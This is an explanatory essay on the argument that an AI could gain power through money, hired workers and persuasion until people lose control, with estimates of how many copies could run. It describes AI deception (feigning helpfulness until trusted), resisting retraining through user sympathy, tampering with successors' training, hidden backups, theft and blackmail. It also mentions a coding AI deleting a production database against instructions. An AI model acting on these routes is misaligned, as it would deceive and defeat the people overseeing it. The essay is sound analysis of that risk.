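# Loss of human control to AI that gains power through money and other people

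## What the argument says and the terms it uses

A person at home with a computer can earn money, hire staff, publish to a large audience, organise a campaign and give orders to people in other countries. None of this takes physical strength, and little of it requires meeting anyone in person. Artificial intelligence (AI) also works through computers, so an AI without a body might gain wealth, followers and staff in the same way. If it did this as well as people do, or better, people might lose control of it and of much else.

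Lawmakers have begun to plan for this risk. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point to California's Senate Bill 53, which includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced AI must identify and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that some consider even human extinction plausible. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first.

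### The five premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI can do what a capable person does through a computer.
2. People have gained great power by those means alone.
3. AI adds advantages of its own, either in numbers and speed or in superior ability.
4. Some AI would use these abilities against its operators' wishes.
5. People would not stop it in time.

If all five premises hold, some AI gains power that its operators never meant it to have, and people lose control of it. Premises 1 to 3 concern ability, 4 concerns motive and 5 concerns defence. Someone who accepts only the premises about ability can conclude only that AI could make somebody, most likely its owner, very powerful. If the AI also has the motive but the defence works, the result is an incident that ends when somebody switches the system off.

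The premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. A reader who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a one in three chance by this route. Each estimate has to assume the earlier premises because they can affect the later ones. For example, a system persuasive enough to gather followers would also be better at talking its overseers out of shutting it down, so a reader who accepts that it has this ability has some reason to expect a weaker defence.

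Bengio and colleagues similarly divide the conditions for a loss of control into sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the AI access and opportunity. The first premise takes this access for granted. A person at a computer usually already has a bank account and a legal name, but an AI starts with whatever permissions people grant it, such as authority to run code, make payments or open accounts online, and would have to obtain the rest.

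### The terms

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI agent | An AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, email or a bank card |
| Human-level AI | AI that can do roughly any work a skilled person can do through a computer |
| Superintelligence | AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning and persuasion |
| Influence | Getting other people to believe or do something, by persuasion, payment, promises, deception or threats |
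| Resources | Money, computing power, property and legal rights that serve many different aims |
| Delegated human action | Physical or legal acts that people carry out on an AI's instructions, whether or not they know that an AI gave them |
| Power | The ability to bring about a wide range of aims, including against opposition |
| Instrumental goal | Something an agent seeks because it helps with other aims, as money does |
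| Misaligned | Having aims, or acting on aims, that the developers and operators did not intend |
| Loss of control | A state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems, or can do so only at extreme cost |
| Takeover | Loss of control that comes about because AI systems seize power |
| Gradual disempowerment | Loss of control that comes about because people hand over decisions step by step, with no seizure of power |

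Influence, resources and delegated human action each help an AI gain more of the others. For example, an AI with a following can receive donations and use them to pay a courier for physical work that software cannot do. AI needs only human-level ability to have an advantage in numbers and speed. The argument relies on superintelligence only when it claims that AI has superior ability.

An AI can be misaligned without being malicious. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot.

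### How much people have to lose before control is gone

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for situations in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition of their report instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this older wording left it unclear whether the term covered situations that people could still reverse at great expense. The new wording includes those situations.

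Apollo distinguishes degrees of loss of control. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. They placed each by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). *Deviation* means events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* means great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* means maximal, permanent harm, such as human extinction. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.

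One of their examples shows how the definitions differ. A coding AI wiped an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. This would be a deviation on Apollo's scale, but it is not a loss of control under the Safety Report's definition, because people easily regained control of the system.

Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a brief catastrophe from a milder, lasting harm that costs as much. They also set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain, which leaves no obvious place in their scale for a world where people live comfortably but can never again overrule AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the Safety Report's definition, does cover such a world. It says control may be impossible to regain even if humanity survives, and that outcomes range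 from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

The words "extremely costly" matter most for an AI that gains power through money and other people. Long before shutdown becomes impossible, employees, customers and followers who depend on such an AI, or simply like it, make it harder to shut down.

Bengio and colleagues analyze only *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. They distinguish it from *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. Active loss of control roughly corresponds to takeover, and passive loss of control to gradual disempowerment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both in one definition.

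*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, an AI that disrupted the food supply would cause a loss of control, even if it were far from superintelligent.

### Why an AI's gain need not be a human loss

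Conversely, an AI could gain power without people losing any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and *power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Power-over can be harmless, as when a basketball coach directs players who have agreed to it, but someone who holds it illegitimately disempowers the people subject to it. Having power-to does not in itself disempower anyone. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients.

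The distinction between power-to and power-over matters because, as Bales shows, a common short argument uses "power" in both senses. It claims that AI will gain power, that one party's power is another's loss, and that people will therefore lose power. The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money and similar resources are instrumental goals for almost any aim, which is a reason to expect AI to seek power-to. Only illegitimate power-over by its nature involves a loss for someone else, so the argument needs a further premise connecting the two.

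He describes three ways people could lose. In *domination*, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over them. In *incapacitation*, people lose the means to build a good daily life, such as food, shelter and social ties. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its say in where civilisation goes. One can happen without another. For example, if humanity kept most of the Earth's resources and lived well on them while AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy, it would be largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

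An AI might seek power over people, either to use their labour or to keep them from interfering. Bales argues that for this to happen, its abilities must fall in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower people but weak enough that it still profits from their work or fears their resistance. The case is also most straightforward if force serves the AI better than trade, which is far from certain. People under attack would fight back, perhaps with AI systems of their own, and buying what one wants often takes fewer resources than seizing it.

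An AI might also take resources that people need, whether or not it cares about controlling people. This case mainly requires *broadly scoped goals*, meaning aims that stretch over long periods and large scales, and does not require a Goldilocks zone. A stock-trading system that aims to keep making more money by any means has such a goal, while a system that has one minute to advise on one trade does not, and has no use for the world's resources.

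Bales ends with ten claims on which the case for radical disempowerment leans:

- On goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven; some of their goals will be broadly scoped; people will lack the control over those goals needed to make them safe for human flourishing; and the goals will reward seeking power.
- On the chances of success: some of these systems will be far more capable than people at relevant tasks; they will outnumber people; and people will voluntarily hand them substantial power.
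- On the surroundings: the Goldilocks zone exists; force works better than peaceful cooperation; and AI systems will gain power-to in settings where this disempowers others.

Radical disempowerment does not require all ten of them, and even all ten would not guarantee it. Bales finds the existing arguments for them speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

An AI without a body needs people to do physical work, so it has a use for human labour, which is half of what the Goldilocks zone requires. But it gets that labour largely by paying and persuading people, and a person who takes a wage from an AI may well end up better off. People lose out from its growing power if it deceives or coerces them, if it crowds them out of resources they need, or if they one day want to stop it and cannot. If an AI runs a business that its owners can still close, humans have not yet lost control, however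 rich the business gets.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea now called gradual disempowerment is older than the computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter the English writer Samuel Butler had signed "Cellarius". Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding to succeed them. He predicted that people would grow more subservient to the machines day by day, without any revolt, and would probably live rather well, as horses and dogs do under human care. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

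The British computing pioneer Alan Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this line in a timeline of early arguments.

The statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone, however clever, in every intellectual activity (passage reproduced on organism.earth). Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the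 claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ...". An article on Gizmodo notes that later writers often drop this condition.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the mechanism into a takeover scenario in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, divides the scenario into four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities grow explosively. Next, it makes a long-term plan in secret while pretending to be nice, and escapes if it has to. Finally, it acts openly. Bostrom's list of "superpowers" includes making money to spend on the takeover, but he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially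 exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. The five premises require less, since they start from what one capable person can do.

### AI agents in late 2026, and four positions

By late 2026 AI agents can do a fair amount of an office assistant's work. In October Caplan (2026), in *How I'm Using AI Agents*, was testing a dozen of them. They booked his train tickets, briefed him on overnight email and found a contract he had overlooked, and they can buy things and fill in forms without waiting for a prompt. Big retailers have adopted shopping by agent, though experts told CBS News that customers should be cautious about handing over a credit card. Results on harder work are mixed. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their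 own, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. In September agents were still weak at browsing real websites unaided, as Hale (2026) reported in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*. In January the evaluation group METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer in its test suite from 14 to 31, which gave it firmer estimates for the newest models. In February, more than seven months ago, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet work alone for as long as a loss of control would require, but that the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

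There are four main positions in the debate. The writer Holden Karnofsky argues that an AI could gain power from a computer, through money and other people, and might do so by sheer numbers without being cleverer than its opponents. Others stress that humanity has never faced a rival more intelligent than itself, so its success against past dangers is a poor guide to this one. A third group expects no seizure of power, because people will hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Sceptics reply that intelligence does not bring power so easily, since getting money, trust and other people's cooperation depends on much besides intelligence.

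## The case that an AI could gain power from a computer, through money and other people

Of the four positions, Karnofsky's requires the least advanced technology. He supposes an AI about as capable as a skilled professional, with the tools of a remote worker but no robots or secret weapon. Remote workers take instructions by email, send invoices and sign contracts on a screen. If a client could deal with such a worker for a year without learning whether it was a person or a program, then a program could gain much of what a person can from the work.

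Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is trying to build something like this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines "powerful AI" in part as AI that has all the interfaces "available to a human working virtually", including mouse and keyboard control and internet access (quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). His definition also requires the AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, but Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on that.

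An ordinary remote worker threatens nobody's control of anything, though. The argument also needs people who went much further by the same means.

### What people have done with words and code

In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), a Nautilus extract from *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord calls it a misconception that an AI would need robots to take control. Without robots an AI can produce only words, pictures and sounds, but he thinks these are exactly what it would need. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words to get millions of other people to win physical contests for them, though they were not the strongest men of their time. An AI that can "entice or coerce people" could do the same.

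Ord is right that a ruler's power comes almost entirely from other people carrying out his orders. But Genghis Khan, Stalin and Hitler had more than words. Genghis Khan led armies in the field, Stalin rose inside a party by giving posts to people he had worked with, and Hitler spoke to crowds who could see him. Once in power, each could send written orders to people who had never met him, which is closer to an AI's situation, but those people obeyed because someone nearby would punish them if they didn't. An AI would have to build a similar system of enforcement or take over an existing one.

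These precedents are also all successes. In the German election of 1928, Hitler's party won under 3 per cent of the vote, with the same speaker and much the same message as it had later. The slump that began the following year made voters more receptive. Nobody keeps a list of the would-be dictators who never had such conditions, so the precedents show that a human mind can gain power this way but give almost no evidence of how often it works.

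Survivorship bias is a weaker objection in the case of an AI than of a person, because an AI can try more often. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten thousand chance of succeeding. A person gets perhaps one attempt in a lifetime, while ten thousand independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But attempts by copies of one model would not be independent, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes, and each exposed failure would make people more wary of the rest.

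*Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction to the subject, cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous founder of Bitcoin, as a precedent for a leader nobody saw. Nakamoto posted a design for a digital currency to a cryptography forum, kept some of the currency before releasing it to the public, and became a multibillionaire when others adopted it. The FAQ treats Nakamoto as a lower bound on what a superintelligent programmer with internet access could do, and Hitler as a lower bound for a superintelligent persuader.

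Neither example shows the least that an AI of ordinary human ability could achieve. Many people have launched digital currencies since Bitcoin, and most of them did not become billionaires. Nakamoto also wrote the software and worked on it with volunteers online for about two years before withdrawing, whereas the FAQ makes it look as if one forum post was enough. Nakamoto's case is still the better evidence of what an AI could do, because strangers put money and labour into a project whose founder they had never seen and could not identify.

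Nakamoto gained wealth from the people who bought bitcoins, but hardly any obedience. They bought because they hoped to profit, and they lost nothing if they ignored the founder's wishes. Turning such a fortune into power means selling coins, hiring people and buying property, and eventually a bank or tax office will ask who the owner is. An AI that gained power over people from a computer would have to get obedience from people it could never meet. Neither Hitler nor Nakamoto shows how far that can go, because Hitler had a body and could
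 meet his followers, and what Nakamoto gained without appearing in person was money.

### From a first income to security from shutdown

Ord and Karnofsky each sketch how an AI might gain power this way. In Ord's version, the AI commits crimes from the start. It hides backup copies around the internet, takes over badly protected computers, steals money, and uses the money, blackmail and propaganda to get people working for it. He thinks it would by then be as powerful as a well-funded criminal underworld and much harder to eliminate. Human criminals have already done each of these things over the internet, as he points out, but none have gone on to take control of the world.

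Karnofsky's version involves more ordinary business, which makes it in some ways easier to believe. Karnofsky imagines the AI starting with an income, earned by copies with the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as software engineers or traders who use mathematical models. How fast the number of copies grows depends on how much a copy earns compared with what it costs to run. If a copy earns twice its cost each year and spends the surplus on more computing power, the number of copies doubles each year, and a thousand copies become a million in ten years. If it earns ten times its cost, the same growth takes three years.

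But other people can rent similar AI, and as they do, competition drives the price of its work down towards the cost of running it, leaving no surplus to reinvest. To earn a surplus, an AI needs something its competitors lack, such as a head start or a willingness to break the law. Karnofsky's picture of AIs quickly amassing huge resources is therefore more convincing for the first system to reach a given level of skill than for one of many.

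An AI with money can then hire people. People already do errands, deliver parcels and set up equipment for clients they know only by email, and they need not know that the client is an AI. Experiments with AI-run shops and hiring sites can test how well current systems manage such workers. Even a competent AI manager is at a disadvantage because it cannot inspect a warehouse in person, so it has to trust what its workers report or pay someone else to check. Each extra helper is also another person who might cheat, quit or tell others what the AI is doing.

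Karnofsky notes that renting computing power usually does not require anyone to appear in person. Some property does need a legal owner, and he suggests that human allies could hold it. A building full of servers would then officially belong to a person, and the authorities would find it hard to see that anything was wrong. But as the legal owner, that person could shut the AI out of the building, and the AI could not realistically go to court to get it back.

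So the AI needs people who will stand by it even when that is risky, which a courier paid by the hour probably won't do. Karnofsky thinks AIs could recruit such allies through deception, manipulation and threats, or through honest promises. They might tell people that AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better. Such a promise is most persuasive to people who already believe the AI will win, so early on, when the AI most needs help, it would have to rely more on money, friendship or lies.

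With enough property and allies, the AI could protect itself from being shut down. Karnofsky imagines one or more "AI headquarters", places where AIs can run servers and make plans without interference. Or the AIs might stay on a company's machines and pretend to do the company's work. If a headquarters gained enough allies and destructive power, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

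Ord puts more weight on backup copies, which he says would make the AI practically impossible to destroy once they were scattered across the world's hard drives. That is true of the files, but they do nothing until somebody loads them onto a machine that can run them, and the largest models need several specialised chips with far more memory than a home computer has. A hidden backup therefore protects an AI against permanent deletion, but to keep earning money and hiring people, the AI also needs hardware, electricity and somebody to pay for them.

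The process then repeats, with more money paying for more copies, which earn more money. Most of the steps so far have human precedents, but there is none for going from a prosperous, well-hidden business to power over the world's governments, unless one counts people who took over a state first. Ord lists several ways an AI might do this, including manipulating the leaders of major powers and improving its own intelligence far beyond the human level. The second drops the assumption that the AI is no cleverer than a person. Karnofsky keeps that assumption and relies instead on the AI having a large number of copies.

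### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky first asks whether AIs could defeat humanity, leaving aside whether they would want to. He supposes that, for some strange reason, people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humans. By defeat he means that people literally end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. He thinks anyone who believes the AIs could win should already be worried, before hearing any argument about what AIs would want.

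Holden Karnofsky thinks AIs could gain power this way even with roughly human abilities. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he says that one can make the whole case for extreme concern while assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human. The case then rests on an enormous number of AIs, each as capable as the most capable humans. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, saw an advantage in this argument, because people who doubt that extra intelligence is worth much in an unpredictable world can still accept that a society might lose to force of numbers.

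There could be many human-level AIs because a developer can train an AI once and then copy it, whereas every surgeon has to spend years learning surgery. Training also takes vastly more computing power than running one copy, so on Karnofsky's account, whoever can afford to train a human-level AI can afford to run a great many copies.

He asks the reader to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, as large as Earth's or nearly as large, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about a large population of AIs without bodies.

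The comparison shows that doing harm does not require being physically present, since the imaginary people could trade, write, hack and hire online like anyone else. AIs may be easier to stop than these people, because humans own the buildings in which AIs run and nobody on Earth can cut the power to another planet. But companies also routinely give AIs access to their code, correspondence and accounts, while the people on the planet are strangers. The comparison also assumes that the whole planet is on one side, which is a large assumption to make about AIs.

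The danger also depends on how many people live there. A few billion hostile experts would be alarming, but a million or two, the population of a city, might be a serious criminal or intelligence problem if they had internet access without being able to defeat the rest of humanity.

### Working out the number of copies

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses comparisons with biology, including the human brain, to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. He assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication), and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second.

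The 10³⁰ operations used in training would run one copy, at 10¹⁴ operations per second, for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.16×10⁷ seconds, so this is about 320 million years of work, or enough to run 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky rounds the number of copies to "several hundred million". He compares them with the staff of Google or Intel, whom they outnumber by more than a thousand to one, and puts their number at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

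More recent figures allow another attempt. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on the training of the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new standards of performance, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). That figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

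The estimate of running cost assumes, for illustration, that a model uses 2×10¹¹ operations per token and produces 10 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Producing one takes roughly two operations for every parameter (internal number) the model uses, so 2×10¹¹ operations corresponds to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, three times the speed of ordinary speech, though much of that text may be reasoning that nobody reads.

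| | Karnofsky's inputs | 2026 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train the model | 10³⁰ | 10²⁶ |
| Operations per second to run one copy | 10¹⁴ | 2×10¹² |
| Seconds of work from the same computing power | 10¹⁶ | 5×10¹³ |
| Copies running for a year | about 320 million | about 1.6 million |

The new estimate of the number of copies is 200 times smaller than Karnofsky's. Training takes 10,000 times less computing power than he assumed, which on its own would cut the number of copies by a factor of 10,000. But each copy also takes 50 times less computing power to run, which offsets part of that reduction.

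The 1.6 million copies would be fewer than the members of the US armed forces and their reserves, and would equal about 0.03 per cent of the world's working-age population. They would not sleep or take holidays, so they would work as many hours as about seven million full-time employees. That is more than the workforce of almost any company, but far less than the population of the planet in Karnofsky's comparison.

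The result depends heavily on the inputs. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that one family of Claude models uses about 450 billion parameters at a time. At the same speed, that figure would reduce the 1.6 million copies to about 350,000. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic's very largest models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which would raise the number again. The calculation counts copies of a model like those of 2026, but it does not measure how good each copy is or whether it can replace a skilled professional. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical results after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities because later training improved them.

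### Why the stock of chips matters more

Estimating the number of copies from the size of a training run gives odd results. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, the estimate falls by nine tenths, even though the company can still run just as many copies on the chips it has. Cheaper training should increase concern about the number of copies, since more organisations can afford it.

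The method also doesn't show how quickly the work gets done. A company that spent 10²⁶ operations on training over 100 days has chips that can perform about 1.2×10¹⁹ operations a second. If it uses the same chips to run the model, it can run 5.8 million copies at once, for as long as it pays for electricity. The method gives the lower figure of 1.6 million because it spreads the training operations over a year instead of 100 days.

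A better approach is to start from the chips. A data-centre chip of the kind that Nvidia, the leading maker, sold in 2023 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Generating text uses a chip inefficiently, because much of the time goes on fetching the model's parameters from memory. If the chip runs at a tenth of its peak, it can run 50 copies, and a million chips can run 50 million. Nvidia has sold millions of chips of this class or better. Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of copies is therefore not absurd, although it now depends on the world's total stock of chips rather than on a single training run.

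A related objection from one of Karnofsky's readers was that a company would have little money left to run AI after spending nearly its whole budget on training it. Karnofsky replied that investors who had funded a speculative project would surely put up as much again once it worked. Chips also keep getting cheaper. This seems right, and it is another reason to consider the chips that people could put to use, regardless of how they have used them recently.

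Only part of the stock of chips runs copies that do outside work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which an AI company uses 19 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 64 per cent for research on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean propose slowing AI development by moving chips out of such research, which in their example raises the customers' share to 51 per cent. If the models stayed the same, 2.7 times as many copies could then work for customers. The proposal would slow the improvement of each copy but increase the number of copies, and both effects matter to an argument based on how many copies there are.

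Karnofsky expects the AIs to increase their own population by researching ways to run more copies on the same hardware. A limited supply of chips would slow this research, because researchers, whether people or AIs, need chips to test their ideas (Tadepalli, 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). In one model that Tadepalli uses, progress in software is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45. Ten times as many researchers with the same chips for experiments would then make progress only about 3.5 times as fast. AI researchers also need chips to run, which leaves fewer for their experiments.

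Karnofsky says that keeping the number of AIs low would not remove the danger as long as the chips exist. He borrows a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If people allowed human-level AI on only a few machines, an AI that escaped could still rent or steal time on the others and run many copies of itself. backslashN similarly argues from Anthropic's figures that agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips may fail if small, unmonitored groups are enough to train dangerous AI. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous abilities require.

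All these totals count copies that could run. Most of the copies running at any moment would be doing customers' accounts or working on programmers' code, on other people's machines. They would strengthen a power-seeking AI only if they shared its aims and could act on them without the machines' owners noticing.

### The objection that an AI has no body

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. On the book's website, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they address how something on a server could hurt people. An AI with internet access, they write, can do anything a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer. It could get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or simply asking. They compare it with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

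The imprisoned crime boss is a better precedent than Hitler for an AI that cannot leave its server, because he too has to work through messages and other people. He has some advantages over the AI. He built his organisation before he went to prison, his people know what happened to those who crossed him, and he may get out one day. A new AI has no such reputation, so it would have to hire its first enforcer without relying on fear.

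Yudkowsky and Soares also give examples of AI models unintentionally getting many people to act. When OpenAI shut down GPT-4o, partly to offer a less flattering model, so many users protested and asked for it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. In another case, an AI model caused hundreds of people to show up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a clever AI could do if it set out to recruit people.

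Both examples involve things that people were glad to do. Complaining to a company about a product takes a few minutes, and going to a parade is an evening out. The examples show that AI can move large numbers of people when little effort is required. The argument depends on whether AI could get people to take on dangerous, illegal or merely tedious work, and keep at it for months.

Robots might make human help less important. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software holds back today's robots more than hardware does, and that a sufficiently smart AI could take control of them by hacking or by deceiving people. Companies might also hand over fleets of robots voluntarily. They add that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. An AI of ordinary human ability could not count on needing so few people, so it would depend on human help until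 robots could replace it.

An AI can therefore affect the physical world by getting people to act for it, as a person does when ordering a meal by phone. But the objection does identify a limit on the AI's speed and secrecy. Fifty million copies can write fifty million letters in a minute, but if the plan requires somebody to move a crate, they have to wait for a person with a van, who works at human speed and may wonder what is in it.

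### The objection that rival AIs would balance one another

If many companies and governments have AI of similar strength, those systems might keep each other in check. Banks, police forces and armies would have such AI too, and most of the world's chips would be running their owners' work. Bales pointed out that people under attack might fight back with their own AI systems.

Karnofsky's original reply was that this works only if the AIs are on different sides. If their aims differ from people's and they are willing to cooperate against humanity, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with humanity's, no matter how many companies built them.

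Another of his readers asked why AIs should cooperate at all, since even small differences between their goals might set them against each other. Karnofsky did not claim to know, but he thought there was at least a reasonably high chance that AIs all built by very similar methods would share many goals, or find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people.

The chance that several models all seek power depends heavily on whether their flaws are independent. Suppose that five companies each have a leading model, and each model has a one in ten chance of being misaligned in a way that makes it seek power. The chance that all five are misaligned is one in 100,000 if the flaws are independent, but one in ten if the same training method produces the same flaw in every model. Copies of a single model are an extreme example because they share the same flaws, so a company that uses copies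 of its model to guard other copies has less protection than it would from the same number of independent models.

Karnofsky has since put more emphasis on the possibility that numbers could favour people. In his 2023 conversation with Wiblin, he described a hopeful outcome where safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and help to stop them, much as law-abiding people keep criminals in check by outnumbering them. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, from 2025, he argued that the side with 90 per cent of the resources usually wins, and that several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones.

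The argument from numbers is therefore only as strong as the case that most AIs, weighted by the chips they run on, would side against people. A single rogue model with a few per cent of the chips would face opponents with the same abilities and far greater numbers, as well as the police. Its advantages would be secrecy and the choice of when to act. Even a lasting balance of power among AIs might not leave people in charge, just as wars between human states have sometimes helped wildlife but still left people deciding what happened to the forests.

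### Whether takeover would be easy or hard

Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by July 2025, when he recorded the interview for 80,000 Hours. His wife is a co-founder and the president of the company, which gives him a large financial interest in it. Wiblin asked him whether a superintelligent AI could fairly easily overpower humanity, or whether, as some sceptics think, it would probably fail because it would be so outnumbered.

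Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to an AI takeover would lie in getting AIs at different companies to work together. He thought people would be in deep trouble if almost all of the AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons, and especially if they were far more capable than humans. He was more hopeful about the period when AI is at roughly human level. If people can make takeover very hard or impossible then, they can get useful work out of the AIs and be better prepared for stronger ones. Even a few months might yield millions of person-years of work, including research on making later systems safe.

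He also described what he would do in the AI's place, which involves much less scheming than using hidden servers and human owners. The best strategy might be to do nothing except stay helpful, honest and harmless. People would put the AI in charge of more and more, while the companies paid for its chips and kept making it more capable. By the time it acted, it might be writing everyone's code. Those who worried about it would have little evidence, because it would never have misbehaved.

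This avoids several of the difficulties with the earlier route, because the AI does not have to earn the money for its own hardware, find a loyal landlord or hide a building. From outside, this would look just like gradual disempowerment until the AI used what people had given it.

Wiblin objected that waiting is also risky for the AI, because a newer model may replace it before its chance comes and may not share its aims. Karnofsky agreed that this could give the AI a deadline. Its best response might be to interfere quietly with the training of its successors, so that they turn out more like it or are willing to make deals with it. He thinks people should watch most closely for this kind of interference. A spectacular attack, such as one with a bioweapon, would in his view be among the AI's worst options, because it would make everyone angry and alert without giving the AI control of anything.

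This version still involves other people. An AI might befriend many users and tell them, with at least apparent honesty, that it was treated unfairly because it had no privacy or property. If a company then tried to change or restrict it, those friends would object. Karnofsky suggests that many AIs might keep quiet about such complaints for a long time and then all speak out at once, when a company could hardly retrain them without looking cruel. To prevent this, he recommends monitoring relationships between people and AIs, and treating AIs as well as possible so that they have less to complain about.

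In the same interview, Karnofsky counts persuasion and cyberattacks among the overrated risks from AI and says the main worry is AI's role in AI research. Money and followers would still help an AI that wanted power, but influence over the next models might be more useful, and an AI could get it by doing the job its developers had given it. If people stay as reckless as they are now, Karnofsky puts the chance that things go well at about 50%.

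## The case that a more intelligent rival would be new to humanity

Karnofsky's argument from numbers works even if no AI is ever cleverer than a person, but another argument assumes AI that is much cleverer. People have survived plagues, wars and tyrants, but they have never faced an opponent that could outthink them, so their past success may not predict how they would fare against one.

### The gorilla problem

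Humans and gorillas share ancestors that lived around ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98 per cent of their genes, as Campanella (2024) notes in *Which AI Risks Matter?* A gorilla is far stronger than a man, but people decide whether gorillas have a forest to live in. Mountain gorillas have increased to more than a thousand because rangers protect them, while other gorilla populations have shrunk because people hunt them and clear the land.

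The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that people could end up in the same position as gorillas if they build machines more intelligent than themselves. He calls this the gorilla problem, as Shah recalls in *Can We Really Control AI?* In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that intelligence gives people power over other species, and that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence. They will then have to keep permanent control of machines much more powerful than they are.

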